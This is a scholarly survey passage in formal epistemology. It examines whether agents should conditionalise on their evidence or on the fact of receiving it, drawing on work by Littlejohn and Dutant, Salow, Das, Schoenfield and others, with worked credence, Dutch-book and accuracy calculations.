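Littlejohn and Dutant also object that appearances can conflict, and their main example is the Penrose triangle. Some sculptures, seen from the right angle, look like a solid triangle whose left side is closer to the viewer than the bottom, the bottom closer than the right, and the right closer than the left. These three propositions cannot all be true. If evidence is whatever appears to be so, then the viewer's evidence seems to be a contradiction.

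No agent can usefully condition on a contradiction. Its probability is 0, so the ratio formula gives no answer. Some philosophers define conditional probabilities without it, so that an agent can condition on a possibility with probability 0. For example, if God picks a whole number at random, the probability of picking 7 might be 0, but the probability that the number is odd, given that it is 7, is still 1. This does not help with the triangle, because a contradiction entails everything and so would support every hypothesis to the maximum degree. All contradictions are also logically equivalent, so an impossible figure with four sides would support exactly the same conclusions as the triangle, including that the figure has three sides.

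Comesaña is open to the idea that there may be no rational response to inconsistent evidence. Littlejohn and Dutant find that too drastic for what they call a boring case of known perceptual error. If a viewer could win $1,000,000 by staking $1 on the left side being closer than the bottom, it would be reasonable to take the bet, and to refuse it if the odds were reversed. Contradictory appearances may also be common outside galleries. If an agent's evidence included whatever its sensors reported, that evidence would be contradictory whenever two sensors disagreed.

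Worldly internalists could instead say that the viewer's evidence is consistent because it excludes some or all of the conflicting propositions. It might include some and not others, but nothing favours one over another from the viewer's perspective, and internalists do not normally let evidence depend on differences that the agent cannot detect. It might include only the claim that most of the propositions are true. That would be wrong for the triangle, because a sculptor can produce the same appearance with all three sides equally close, and the viewer may reasonably suspect that all the propositions are false. In this case, it seems right to say that the evidence includes none of the propositions.

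It seems wrong for another case, which Littlejohn and Dutant call Music Store. A cellist tests a friend's knowledge of orchestral instruments by pointing at them and marking each answer with a tick or a cross. The friend answers confidently, but then glimpses at least one cross in her notebook. His evidence now seems to include each identification and also the fact that at least one of them is wrong. If it included none of the identifications, he would have to suspend judgement about every instrument because of a single mistake, which looks like an overreaction. It is more plausible that his evidence includes the proposition that most of the identifications are correct. If he is certain that at least 15 out of 20 are right, and has no reason to trust some more than others, he can be at least .75 confident in each. So worldly internalists need a principled reason for treating the music shop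 differently from the triangle.

According to Littlejohn and Dutant, Comesaña is the only worldly internalist to have addressed the problem. His reply uses the condition that an experience supplies evidence only if it is undefeated. The conflict between the sides of the triangle might defeat all three appearances, while a cross in a notebook might leave most of the identifications undefeated. He does not say how defeat works, but argues that everyone needs an account of how learning one thing can remove another from a person's evidence.

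Littlejohn and Dutant accept that others need such an account, but they think that classical internalists need it at most for facts about experience. They also object that the reply reverses the usual order of explanation, since it makes a proposition evidence because the agent is justified in believing it. This matters less to Comesaña than to someone who wants evidence to explain all justification, because he already holds that experience can justify a belief without being evidence for it. Finally, they point out that the condition can only remove appearances. It doesn't appear to the friend in the shop that most of his answers are correct, so removing some of his appearances cannot leave him with that as his evidence.

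Their most serious objection is that an account of defeat might leave no role for evidence. Whether one mistake should make the friend distrust his other answers depends on how likely those answers are to be wrong given that one answer is. If he has credences about that, those credences can determine what he should believe without his also deciding which appearances count as evidence.

A calculation with invented figures supports them. Suppose that the friend gives 20 answers and thinks that each has a .95 chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 are right is .95²⁰, or about .36. After he sees that there is at least one cross, his credence in any particular answer should be (.95 − .36)/(1 − .36), or about .92, so he loses very little confidence. In the triangle, one trick of construction produces all three appearances, so the errors are not independent, and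 a viewer who knows this should lose confidence in all three together. In both cases the agent conditions on how things appeared and on the news that something was wrong, and never has to treat a false proposition as evidence.

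## Externalism, on which the evidence is what the agent has in fact learned

Externalists hold that the agent in front of the red wall has better evidence in the good case than its deceived twin has in the bad one. The agent sees that the wall is red and so learns that it is. The twin has the same experience but learns nothing about the wall's colour. Externalists usually add that evidence is always true. If so, neither agent conditions on a falsehood, whereas a worldly internalist's agent may do so in the bad case. However, the twin cannot tell how little evidence it has.

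### Evidence as knowledge

The best-known version is Timothy Williamson's. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, he identifies a person's evidence with the propositions she knows, which he abbreviates as E = K. Only true propositions can be known, so "the wall is red" is not part of the twin's evidence. It is part of the other agent's evidence if, as people normally suppose, looking at a wall in good light is enough to know its colour.

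Externalism does not depend on E = K. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, explains having evidence in terms of reliability instead, and still gives evidence probability 1. What matters for updating is whether an agent's evidence always settles what its evidence is. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, calls the claim that it does the access principle, and divides it in two:

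- Positive access: if p is part of an agent's evidence, the evidence entails that p is part of it.
- Negative access: if p is not part of an agent's evidence, the evidence entails that p is not part of it.

If externalists are right about the red wall, negative access is false. The twin's evidence does not include "the wall is red", but it does not entail that this proposition is missing either. If it did, the twin could work out that a lamp was shining.

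We can model this by treating an agent's total evidence as the set of possibilities it leaves open. The agent starts with credence .9 in the good case and .1 in the bad case.

| | Total evidence e | Credence in red after conditioning on e | Credence in red after conditioning on Ee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good case | {good} | 1 | 1 |
| Bad case | {good, bad} | .9 | 0 |

In the bad case, e is trivial and conditioning on it changes nothing, because the agent already knew that it was in one of the two cases. But conditioning on Ee would make the agent certain that the wall is white, because its evidence is e only in the bad case. An agent that metaconditionalised would therefore never be fooled by the lamp. Schwarz points out that it is natural to think an agent that cannot tell the cases apart could not reliably update in this way.

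### Scepticism and fallible senses

Classical internalists have to rely on the agent's prior to explain why it should trust its eyes. Externalists can say that in the good case the agent's evidence rules out the lamp. Similarly, a person who sees her hands has evidence that she has hands, while a handless brain in a vat with the same experiences lacks that evidence and cannot discover this.

Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, objects that externalism makes some things too easy to learn. Suppose he rolls two dice and puts a wax apple on his desk if both land on six, and otherwise a real apple that looks the same. A visitor who knows the arrangement looks at the desk and sees a real apple, but surely she cannot tell by looking that the dice did not both land on six.

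An externalist might answer that the dice could easily have landed differently, so she does not learn that the apple is real. Schwarz therefore changes the case so that the apple is wax if and only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both 9. They are 4 and 3, and there is no nearby situation in which they are both 9. It still seems wrong that someone who did not know the digits could rule out two nines by looking at an apple.

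Schwarz's own answer to the sceptic is that deceptive scenarios have low prior probability. Someone who has seen 112 ravens, all black, should expect the next one to be black too, although her evidence does not entail it. That is reasonable only if she initially gave more credence to worlds where the pattern continues. Everyone needs such priors for ravens, so Schwarz sees no reason to treat walls and apples differently. Externalists need them for walls too, since in their model the twin's .9 comes entirely from its prior. Fear of scepticism is therefore a weak reason to accept externalism, though externalism may still be true.

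A better reason is that people and instruments gather information by fallible means, which sometimes deliver false information without giving any clue that they have done so. Das explains the failure of negative access this way in *Externalism and the Value of Information*. Salow sets out a related argument by Brian Weatherson and thinks it may be the best one against his own position. Its premises are that rational agents can be wrong about any subject outside epistemology and that only truths can be evidence. So a rational agent may believe p when p is false, and fail to realise that p is not part of its evidence. If negative access were true, the agent's evidence would entail that p was not part of it, and failing to notice this would seem irrational.

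A classical internalist can reply that an ideally rational agent is never wrong about its own experience, but this reopens the dispute about luminosity. The reply is also less convincing for a machine with a faulty sensor than for a person with a headache.

In some everyday cases, too, the real thing is easier to identify than a fake. Salow adapts an example from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio in which you are waiting in a coffee shop for a school friend you have not seen for years. Several strangers come in who look familiar enough that you cannot rule out that each is your friend, but when she arrives you recognise her at once. Salow replies that you did not know beforehand that you would recognise her. If you had known, you could have concluded from a stranger's vaguely familiar face that the stranger was not your friend. The example therefore does not show that you were ever unable to tell what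 your evidence was.

### Whether the deceived agent is irrational

The twin's evidence supports a credence of .9 that the wall is red. But the twin is internally identical to the agent in the good case, so if that agent is certain that the wall is red, the twin presumably is too. Schwarz notes that the twin's beliefs then do not match its evidence, and that the twin is in that sense irrational. This seems unfair, since the twin looked just as carefully and reasoned in the same way.

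Externalists can say that the twin has an excuse, because it is following a habit that usually makes its beliefs fit its evidence. This distinction between being rational and being blameless is reasonable, but it is less helpful to an agent deciding how confident to be. The advice to be certain in one case and .9 confident in the other is no use to an agent that cannot respond differently to the two.

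Schwarz also considers a version of the example in which the agent responds correctly, with credence 1 in the good case and .9 in the bad. This agent cannot always know its own credences. If the twin knew that it was only .9 confident and was sure that it had updated correctly, it could infer that the wall was white. This is an odd description of a person looking at a wall, but it is the right version for testing conditionalisation because its agent follows the rule.

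### Rigging an inquiry

Before it looks, this agent can calculate what credence it expects to have afterwards. It has a .9 chance of ending up certain that the wall is red and a .1 chance of staying where it is:

Expected future credence in red = .9 × 1 + .1 × .9 = .99.

The agent therefore expects that merely looking will make it more confident, although it is only .9 confident now. A classical internalist's agent does not expect this. When its prior included walls that would not look red, its credence in a red wall was .45. That credence was equally likely to move to .9 or to 0, and the average of those is .45.

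Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection requires an agent's present credence to equal the credence it expects to have later. Gallow calls an updating plan biased in favour of a proposition if the agent's expected later credence in that proposition is higher than its present one.

Salow shows what is wrong with such a bias by imagining someone who wants evidence that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. Ordinary attempts to arrange this are self-defeating. If he asks a loyal friend to tell him only if they like him, her silence will be evidence that they don't. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew that it would mention only incriminating facts. These facts count against the defendant only if they are more incriminating than she expected.

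If externalists are right about the red wall, he has a better method. He asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if he is popular and to shine a red lamp on it if he is not. Then he looks at the wall. Suppose he starts with credence .5 that he is popular. If he is, he learns that the wall is red and becomes certain of his popularity. If he is not, he learns nothing and stays at .5. His expected future credence is therefore .75, with no risk that his credence will fall. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that looking at a red wall never gives anyone more evidence about its colour than that it appears red. He admits that it is a deep puzzle how to accept this without becoming a sceptic.

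One reply is that the wall stops being a source of knowledge once a friend has tampered with it. Salow answers that the case can be set up so that unpopularity is as improbable and remote as red lamps ordinarily are, and then it is unclear why the prepared wall should differ from any other. Even looking at an ordinary wall has the same defect on this view, since it can support the hypothesis that the wall is the colour it looks but can never count against that hypothesis.

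Another reply is that the man may gain evidence without its being rational for him to become more confident, because he cannot tell that he has gained it. Salow's answer adds the sound of a bird. Suppose that someone who hears a real bird call learns that there is a bird nearby, although he could not tell the call from a good bird flute. If the man is popular, his friend will arrange a red wall and a real bird. If he is not, she will toss a coin to decide which of the two to fake. With a starting credence of .5 the figures are as follows:

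| What the friend arranges | Credence beforehand | What his evidence rules out | New credence that he is popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular: red wall, real bird | .50 | Both fakes | 1 |
| Unpopular: white wall under a red lamp, real bird | .25 | The flute | .67 |
| Unpopular: red wall, bird flute | .25 | The lamp | .67 |

In the middle row he learns that the bird is real, which rules out the flute but does not rule out that the wall is red as well. His credence that he is popular becomes .50/.75, or about .67. The bottom row works the same way. He knows in advance that his evidence will support a credence of at least .67 whatever happens, so he cannot later claim that he was unaware of any gain. He can repeat the procedure. If he is unpopular, his credence rises to .8 after another round and to about .89 after a third. Gallow describes a similar series of experiments with a ball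 under one of three cups, and calls it self-delusion rather than inquiry.

The same trick works with limited eyesight. In an example of Williamson's, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and she can judge its position only to within one minute. If it points to 53, her evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. The friend could set such a clock to 53 if the man is popular and toss a coin between 52 and 54 if he is not. The man can rule out nothing if he is popular, but if he is unpopular he can rule out one of the two unpopular settings, so his credence that he is popular rises from .5 to .67. Salow replies that the man's evidence should depend on his best guess about the hand, which he can know, and not on where it points. From a guess of 51, for instance, he could infer that the hand was not at 53 and so that he was unpopular.

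If evidence is true, the agent loses no information, and the access principle holds for its future evidence, then the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so the agent's expected future credence equals its current credence. Salow shows that wherever the access principle fails, the possibilities must have the structure of either the wall example or the clock example, and someone could use them to bias an inquiry. His proof assumes that there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence and that the agent knows what each one supports.

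Salow accepts that some readers will prefer to conclude that biased inquiry is possible after all. He also has a less drastic suggestion himself.

*Elusive Externalism* argues that the access principle has exceptions, but that rational agents can never suspect that they are exceptions themselves. An agent that cannot suspect this cannot plan to exploit it. The proposal does not cover the red-wall agent, because that agent knows before looking that it may be in the bad case.

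### A sure loss

If the agent will buy or sell any bet at its expected value, the bias also makes it vulnerable to a bookmaker who knows no more about the wall than the agent does.

Before the agent looks, the bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays $1 in the bad case. The agent's credence in the bad case is .1, so it buys the ticket for $.10. After the agent looks, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the price the agent then considers fair. That price is $0 in the good case, where the agent has become certain that the wall is red, and $.10 in the bad case, where its credences have not changed.

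So far the agent loses $.10 in the good case and breaks even in the bad. To make the loss the same in both cases, the bookmaker adds a side bet before the agent looks, on which the agent gains $.01 in the good case and loses $.09 in the bad. The agent considers this bet fair because .9 × $.01 equals .1 × $.09.

| | Good case | Bad case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the ticket | −$.10 | −$.10 |
| Sells it back | $0 | +$.10 |
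| Side bet | +$.01 | −$.09 |
| Total | −$.09 | −$.09 |

The loss comes from the biased expectation. The agent pays $.10 for a ticket that it expects to sell for $.01 (.9 × $0 + .1 × $.10). The difference of $.09 equals the gap between .9 and .99.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a diachronic Dutch book. Some use such bets to argue for conditionalisation, because an agent that plans to update differently can be open to a foreseeable loss. Gallow notes in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems behind this argument assume the propositions an agent might learn exclude one another. The sets {good} and {good, bad} overlap, so the theorems do not guarantee that the red-wall agent avoids such a loss.

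Das identifies two conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for an updating plan to be immune to such bets. In the rough formulation of a Jowett Society abstract (2018), a plan is transparent if an agent that follows it is certain what its evidence is, and reflective if the agent cannot use the plan for biased inquiry. In the red wall example, conditionalisation is not transparent, because the twin is uncertain whether its evidence is {good} or {good, bad}.

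### Whether the agent could learn from its own prices

The bookmaker's plan requires the agent to name a price after looking. But the agent knows it would ask $.10 for the ticket only in the bad case. If it notices that it is about to ask $.10, it can infer that the wall is white and ask $1 instead. It then gains $.81 in the bad case and loses $.09 in the good case, which is a fair gamble and not a sure loss.

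Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine this escape with an agent that becomes certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but keeps a credence of .5 in heads if it lands tails. They think the agent is entitled to learn from its prices, but that this leaves externalists with a dilemma. If the agent learns from its prices, it stops being ignorant of its own credences, and stops violating Reflection, as soon as it acts in a way that reveals those credences. If it does not learn from them, the bookmaker can exploit it. Hiding the prices makes little difference, since the bookmaker can offer a small test bet and watch whether the agent accepts.

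The agent does better if the bookmaker has to fix all his offers in advance. Suppose he commits to offering $.05 for the ticket after the agent looks. In the good case the agent sells and is $.05 down, but in the bad case it keeps a ticket that pays $1. Zollman and Dorst report that no fixed series of offers can guarantee a loss for such an agent. They leave open whether fixed offers are the fair test or restrict the bookmaker too much.

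That defence does not cover an agent with two independent senses. In the example of the wall and the bird, the bookmaker could pay the man $.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the man is popular, and later sell it back to him for $.66. The man's later credence is at least .67 in every case, so he always accepts and loses $.16. Because he would accept in every case, he learns nothing from accepting.

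Das uses a similar structure to show that externalists may have to advise against looking. An agent is .99 confident that a wall is red and, independently, .99 confident that it is made of sandalwood. A lamp could make the wall look red when it isn't, and perfume could make it smell of sandalwood when it isn't. After entering the room, the agent can take a gamble that pays $100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood, and costs $5,000 otherwise. At its present credences the gamble has an expected value of −$1.49, so it would refuse. But if exactly one of the two appearances is false, the agent will be .99 confident that both are true, and it will accept and lose. Entering the room and then deciding therefore has an expected value of −$.99, so the agent would rather refuse now. If only the wall's colour were at stake, looking first would never make the agent's decisions worse by its own estimate.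 The problem therefore depends on having several fallible senses that can fail separately, as most agents do.

Externalists might hope that agents are too noisy to learn much about themselves from their own actions. Zollman and Dorst describe an agent with an underlying credence of .6 that acts on .6 plus a random error. If it accepts an even bet, it cannot be sure that its credence was at least .5. Such noise is plausible in people, and it would let them stay ignorant of their own credences. But it also makes the betting test harder to apply, because a noisy agent might refuse any given bet. Even an agent with credence .75 in heads and .75 in tails would no longer be certain to lose.

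Other replies reject the conclusion that externalists have drawn from the bets. According to Schwarz, Das concludes that arguments from betting losses should not decide how agents update, because in externalist cases they favour metaconditionalisation, which breaks plausible links between evidence and belief. The twin, for example, would have to be certain that the wall is white even though its evidence leaves open that the wall is red. Zendejas Medina argues that the betting argument rests on a misunderstanding of what it takes to carry out an earlier plan, while Gallow keeps externalism and replaces conditionalisation with another rule. Externalists who give up the betting argument but want to keep conditionalisation lose one of the main reasons for adopting the rule. They cannot simply appeal to expected accuracy instead, because Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*,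 finds that arguments from expected accuracy are also in tension with externalism.

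## Which proposition gives the more accurate beliefs

Before its evidence arrives, an agent that wants accurate beliefs can choose the updating plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove that under certain conditions this plan is conditionalisation. Schoenfield shows that these conditions are more restrictive than they seem. When the conditions fail, the agent should expect conditioning on Ee to give it more accurate beliefs than conditioning on e.

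### Greaves and Wallace's result

The agent has a prior P and knows that it will learn which of several propositions is true. These propositions exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. A plan assigns a set of credences to each of them, and the agent must adopt the same credences wherever it learns the same thing. Without this restriction, the best plan would simply be to believe whatever is true. The result follows in four steps:

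1. The propositions sort the possible situations into groups, one for each thing the agent might learn. Under any plan, the agent has the same credences throughout a group.
2. The plan's expected inaccuracy is the sum of what the groups contribute. The credences that the agent plans for one group have no effect on the others, so it can choose the best credences for each group separately.
3. Within the group where e is true, P gives the situations the same relative weights as P(· | e). The best credences for that group are therefore the ones with the lowest expected inaccuracy according to P(· | e).
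4. If the measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper, those credences are P(· | e) itself.

In the valve example, the feed has probability .75 of showing "closed". The agent will have credence .96 that the valve is closed if the feed shows "closed", and .32 if it shows "open". Before reading the feed, the agent expects this plan to have an inaccuracy of .75 × (.96 × .04) + .25 × (.32 × .68), or about .083. If the agent ignored the feed, its expected inaccuracy would stay at .16.

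Strictly, the result is about what an agent should plan to do. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) point out in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* that showing the agent should carry out the plan requires a further premise, such as that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. They add that some decision theorists permit risk aversion, and so deny that an agent must always minimise expected inaccuracy.

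### The two conditions

Step 3 assumes that the agent learns e in exactly the situations where e is true. If the agent might receive e when it is false, or miss e when it is true, the calculation scores credences that the agent would not actually have. Schoenfield traces the assumption to partitionality, which Greaves and Wallace state, and factivity, which they use without stating. Partitionality alone is a strong requirement, and Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, adopts it for his proofs but concedes that it is not really defensible as a general assumption about evidence.

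Schoenfield's lemma is that an agent satisfies both conditions if and only if, for every proposition e that it might receive as its total evidence, it is certain that e is true exactly when Ee is true. Her proof starts from the fact that the propositions of the form Ee always exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. The agent must have one total body of new evidence and cannot have two. (If it receives nothing, we count its evidence as a tautology.)

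Suppose that both conditions hold.

1. By factivity, whatever the agent receives is true.
2. By partitionality, exactly one of the propositions it might receive is true.
3. The agent will receive one of these propositions, so it must receive the true one. Therefore, if e is true, the agent receives e.

Steps 1 and 3 together imply that e is true exactly when Ee is. For the other direction, suppose the agent is certain that each e is true exactly when the corresponding Ee is.

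1. It is then certain that it receives e only if e is true, which is factivity.
2. The propositions of the form Ee exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. Each e is true in the same situations as its Ee, so the propositions the agent might receive do so too, which is partitionality.

### Schoenfield's theorem

To drop the two conditions, the agent has to score each set of credences in the situations where it would actually adopt them. If C is the set of credences it plans to adopt on receiving e, then

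The expected inaccuracy of the plan is the sum of P(w) × I(C, w) over every e and every world w in which Ee is true.

The worlds are now grouped by what the agent receives, and each world belongs to exactly one group. Greaves and Wallace's four steps therefore still work with Ee in place of e, so the best credences for an agent that receives e are P(· | Ee). The proof holds whether or not e is true.

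Conditionalisation does well in the original result because there it coincides with metaconditionalisation. Conditioning on Ee makes the agent certain of Ee, so the theorem implies that an agent that updates in the most accurate way is always certain what evidence it has just received. Many externalists will dislike this consequence, but they cannot avoid it by requiring rational agents to satisfy factivity and partitionality. By the lemma, such agents treat e and Ee as equivalent, so conditioning on e would also make them certain of Ee.

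Schoenfield argues that rational agents must metaconditionalise if the rational updating rules are the ones with the greatest expected accuracy. She does not claim outright that they must metaconditionalise, and she thinks that rejecting the premise about accuracy is the most promising option for anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable.

### True evidence that does not arrive

Her radio example shows how conditionalisation can do worse even when evidence is always true. Suppose the listener has a credence of .4 that it is raining in Singapore. If it is raining, her radio has a .75 chance of picking up a report of it. If it is not, no station will report rain.

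| | Prior credence |
| --- | --- |
| Rain, and she receives the report | .30 |
| Rain, but she hears only static | .10 |
| No rain, and she hears only static | .60 |

If she receives the report, both rules make her certain of rain. If she hears static and receives nothing that counts as evidence, conditionalisation leaves her credence in rain at .4. Metaconditionalisation lowers it to .10/.70, or about .14, because she would probably have received a report if it had been raining. Her expected inaccuracy about the rain is .132 if she plans to conditionalise and about .086 if she plans to metaconditionalise.

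Counting the static as evidence would remove the difference but, as with the reporter's accent, the listener would then always have to notice what she had not heard.

### Evidence that may be false

Littlejohn and Dutant use the theorem against worldly internalism, on which an agent can receive e even when e is false. They begin with Nate, a good but fallible election forecaster. You think his forecast has a .9 chance of being right, and then you hear him predict that your candidate will win. It would be strange to become certain of victory, since you knew he might be wrong. You should instead update on the fact that Nate made this forecast. Littlejohn and Dutant argue that if evidence can be false, receiving it is like hearing one of Nate's forecasts.

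Their main example concerns someone who has become very good at recognising Farrow and Ball's colours after a period of isolation with only paint catalogues. She is about to see a wall painted in either Mouse's Back, a grey-brown, or Whale's Breath. Following Comesaña and McGrath, they treat the look of a wall as a property of the wall, and they assume that this wall will have the look of one colour or the other. Errors can arise because the lighting gives the wall the look of the wrong colour, or because the viewer experiences the wall as having a look that it does not have.

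Let L be the proposition that the wall has the look of Mouse's Back, and EL the proposition that L is her total evidence. Her credence that the paint is Mouse's Back given L is .9, as is her credence in L given that she receives L as evidence. The same figures hold for Whale's Breath. She looks at the wall, and it seems to her to have the look of Mouse's Back.

If she conditions on L, she becomes certain of L. There is a .1 chance that she is wrong, so her expected inaccuracy about L is .9 × 0 + .1 × 1 = .10. If she conditions on EL, her credence in L is .9 and her expected inaccuracy is .9 × .01 + .1 × .81 = .09. The gap is small because her eyes are good. If she had only a .6 chance of being right about L, her expected inaccuracy would be .40 if she conditioned on L and .24 if she conditioned on EL.

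The two updates also disagree about the paint:

| | Conditioning on L | Conditioning on EL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in L | 1 | .90 |
| Expected inaccuracy about L | .10 | .09 |
| Credence that the paint is Mouse's Back | .90 | .82 |
| Expected inaccuracy about the paint | .154 | .148 |

The credence of .82 allows for both kinds of error. There is a .9 chance that the wall has the look she takes it to have, in which case the probability that the paint is Mouse's Back is .9. There is a .1 chance that it has the other look, in which case that probability is .1. The total is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82.

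This assumes that her experience provides no further information about the paint once the wall's actual look is given, which may not hold. If the same bad light caused both errors, so that they always occurred together, they would cancel out. She could then be certain that the paint was Mouse's Back while remaining only .9 confident about the wall's look. Conditioning on EL takes such connections into account, but conditioning on L gives .9 regardless of them.

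### A Jeffrey-style compromise

A worldly internalist might suggest that an agent with fallible evidence should give it some weight without becoming certain of it. In the paint example, the viewer could use Jeffrey's rule with a weight of .9 on L and .1 on its negation. Her credence is then again .9 in L and, if the independence assumption holds, .82 in the paint being Mouse's Back. But this compromise leaves her uncertain what evidence she has received. If the two looks were equally probable beforehand, her credence in EL is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, whereas conditioning on EL would have made it 1. Since EL is true, Littlejohn and Dutant conclude that the compromise guarantees her a less accurate credence in EL. The compromise also needs a value for the probability of L given EL, so it already relies on the conditional credence that metaconditionalisation uses.

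They consider it even worse to become certain of both L and EL. Before looking, the viewer would pay $.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if her evidence is false. After looking, she would be certain that her evidence was true and would give the ticket away. She can foresee that she will lose $.10 whatever happens.

### Three replies for worldly internalists

If the agent should condition on Ee, worldly internalism loses its apparently easy explanation of why experience justifies confidence about the world. That explanation relied on conditioning on e. If e is "the wall is red", the probability that the wall is red given e is obviously 1. Worldly internalists must instead explain why a red wall is probable given Ee. They usually assume that an agent has this evidence exactly when it has the matching experience. Ee is then true exactly when Vp is, so they have to explain the same trust in experience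 as classical internalists do.

One reply is to require a rational agent to be certain in advance that its future evidence will be true, even though it knows that evidence can be false. Such an agent has no reason to hedge. Littlejohn and Dutant find this certainty unreasonable. They also appeal to the Principal Principle, the rule that an agent's credences should match the objective chances it knows. A viewer who has tested her eyesight and found that she misjudges what she sees one time in ten cannot follow this rule and also be certain that she will judge correctly next time.

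A worldly internalist could instead deny that rational agents must choose the plan with the greatest expected accuracy. Littlejohn and Dutant answer that any sensible rule must allow for the possibility that the evidence is false, and so needs a value for P(p | Ee). This answer is incomplete, because someone who thinks that rational belief depends only on what the evidence supports may see no need to allow for that possibility. However, she must then recommend a plan that the agent expects to be less accurate. In the paint example, she cannot defend this by saying that the better plan is too hard to follow, since both plans require the viewer to respond only to her own experience.

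The remaining reply denies that a rational agent must treat Ee and Vp as equivalent. Someone can know all the non-moral facts about an action but be unsure whether it is wrong, because she is unsure whether utilitarianism is true. Similarly, an agent might know what experience it is having but be unsure what evidence that experience provides. Littlejohn and Dutant doubt that a philosophically informed agent would be unsure, since worldly internalists take the connection between experience and evidence for granted. They also argue that Comesaña's point about subject matter counts against his own view. If evidence can be false, then Ee is about the agent's mind and not about the wall, so anyone who thinks that Vp has the wrong subject matter to support beliefs about walls should think the same of Ee.

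### Conditioning on a false certainty

Rescorla and Pettigrew defend conditionalisation without assuming factivity, which may seem to conflict with Schoenfield's theorem. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, explain why the usual betting argument needs the assumption. An agent has credence .8 in e and .4 in the conjunction of h and e, so P(h | e) is .5. But it plans to have credence .4 in h if it becomes certain of e. A bookmaker offers it three deals at prices it considers fair:

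- Beforehand, it pays $.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if h and e are both true.
- It also pays $.08 for a ticket that pays $.40 if e is false.
- Once it is certain of e, it sells the bookmaker a ticket for $.40 that pays $1 if h is true.

If e is true, the two $1 tickets cancel out and the agent loses $.08. If the agent becomes certain of e although e and h are both false, it gains $.32, so its loss is not guaranteed. Rescorla solves this by having the bookmaker call off the last sale if e turns out to be false. Because the agent is certain of e, this condition doesn't change the sale's value to it, but it now loses $.08 in every case.

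Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, starts instead from a version of Reflection, on which an agent's prior must be a weighted average of the sets of credences it might have later. Suppose the agent will become certain of one of several mutually exclusive propositions, including e, and let P_new be the credences it would adopt on becoming certain of e. P_new gives e credence 1, and the other possible sets give it 0, so the weight of P_new must be P(e). By the same reasoning, P(h and e) must equal P(e) × P_new(h). Dividing by P(e) gives P_new(h) = P(h | e), without assuming that e is true. Pettigrew shows that an agent that violates this version of Reflection is open to a sure loss, and that it could have had credences that were more accurate in total, before and after the update, however things turned out.

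As Staffel and De Bona stress, these arguments take as given what the agent becomes certain of. Schoenfield's theorem bears on whether the agent should have become certain of it.

In the paint example, both updates satisfy Pettigrew's principle. The viewer's prior is an average of the credences she would get by conditioning on one look or the other, and also an average of the credences she would get by conditioning on which look she receives as evidence. Pettigrew's accuracy argument compares credences across every combination of a possible world and a possible update, but it does not use the probabilities of those combinations, so it cannot show that one plan has lower expected inaccuracy than the other.

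In the red wall example, the principle counts against worldly internalism. If the agent's evidence is "the wall is red" in both the good and the bad case, its later credence in a red wall can only be 1, so its prior of .9 is not an average of its possible later credences. The agent would have been more accurate in both cases with a credence of .95 before and after looking. The total inaccuracy of the two credences would have been .005 instead of .01 in the good case, and 1.805 instead of 1.81 in the bad case.

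Pettigrew has some doubts about the principle. He does not mind that it condemns the combined credences of someone who has taken a drug that will make her confident she can fly, because her later credence is irrational. He is less sure that it should condemn someone whose evidence permits two sets of credences and who knows she will switch from one to the other overnight. A worldly internalist who considers both .9 and 1 rational would have to defend a similar switch by an agent that knew beforehand exactly how the wall would look.

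### Scoring the responses to the red wall

We compare four policies for the red-wall agent, which starts with credence .9 in the good case. Each policy's score is the expected inaccuracy of the agent's later credence that the wall is red.

| Policy | Credence in good case | Credence in bad case | Expected inaccuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Become certain of red in both cases | 1 | 1 | .9 × 0 + .1 × 1 = .10 |
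| Stay at .9 in both cases | .9 | .9 | .9 × .01 + .1 × .81 = .09 |
| Conditionalise on externalist evidence | 1 | .9 | .9 × 0 + .1 × .81 = .081 |
| Metaconditionalise on externalist evidence | 1 | 0 | .9 × 0 + .1 × 0 = 0 |

A worldly internalist who conditions on "the wall is red" becomes certain that the wall is red in both cases. A classical internalist keeps a credence of .9, and so does a worldly internalist who metaconditionalises. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, no policy that gives the same credence in both cases can have an expected score better than .09.

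Externalist conditionalisation does slightly better because it makes the agent certain in the good case without misleading it in the bad one. Metaconditionalising on externalist evidence achieves a perfect score because it makes the deceived agent certain that it is deceived. But both policies require the agent to respond differently to cases it cannot tell apart.

This is a problem for externalists who want to justify conditionalisation by its accuracy. If the agent must respond the same way in both cases, it cannot follow their policy and does best by staying at .9. If it can respond differently, externalists need to explain why it should accept a score of .081 when it could score 0.

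Schoenfield considers Aaron Bronfman's proposal to exclude plans an agent cannot competently carry out. She replies that agents can be wrong about their abilities, so the proposal has strange results if the choice of plans depends on what the agent thinks it can do. For example, a parent might wrongly believe that she will be unable to avoid being certain that her child is the best player on the team. Even if she can see perfectly well, when the time comes, that the child is mediocre, the proposal would still require her to be certain that the child is the best. Schoenfield adds that a rule tailored to each agent's limitations would look nothing like ordinary conditionalisation.

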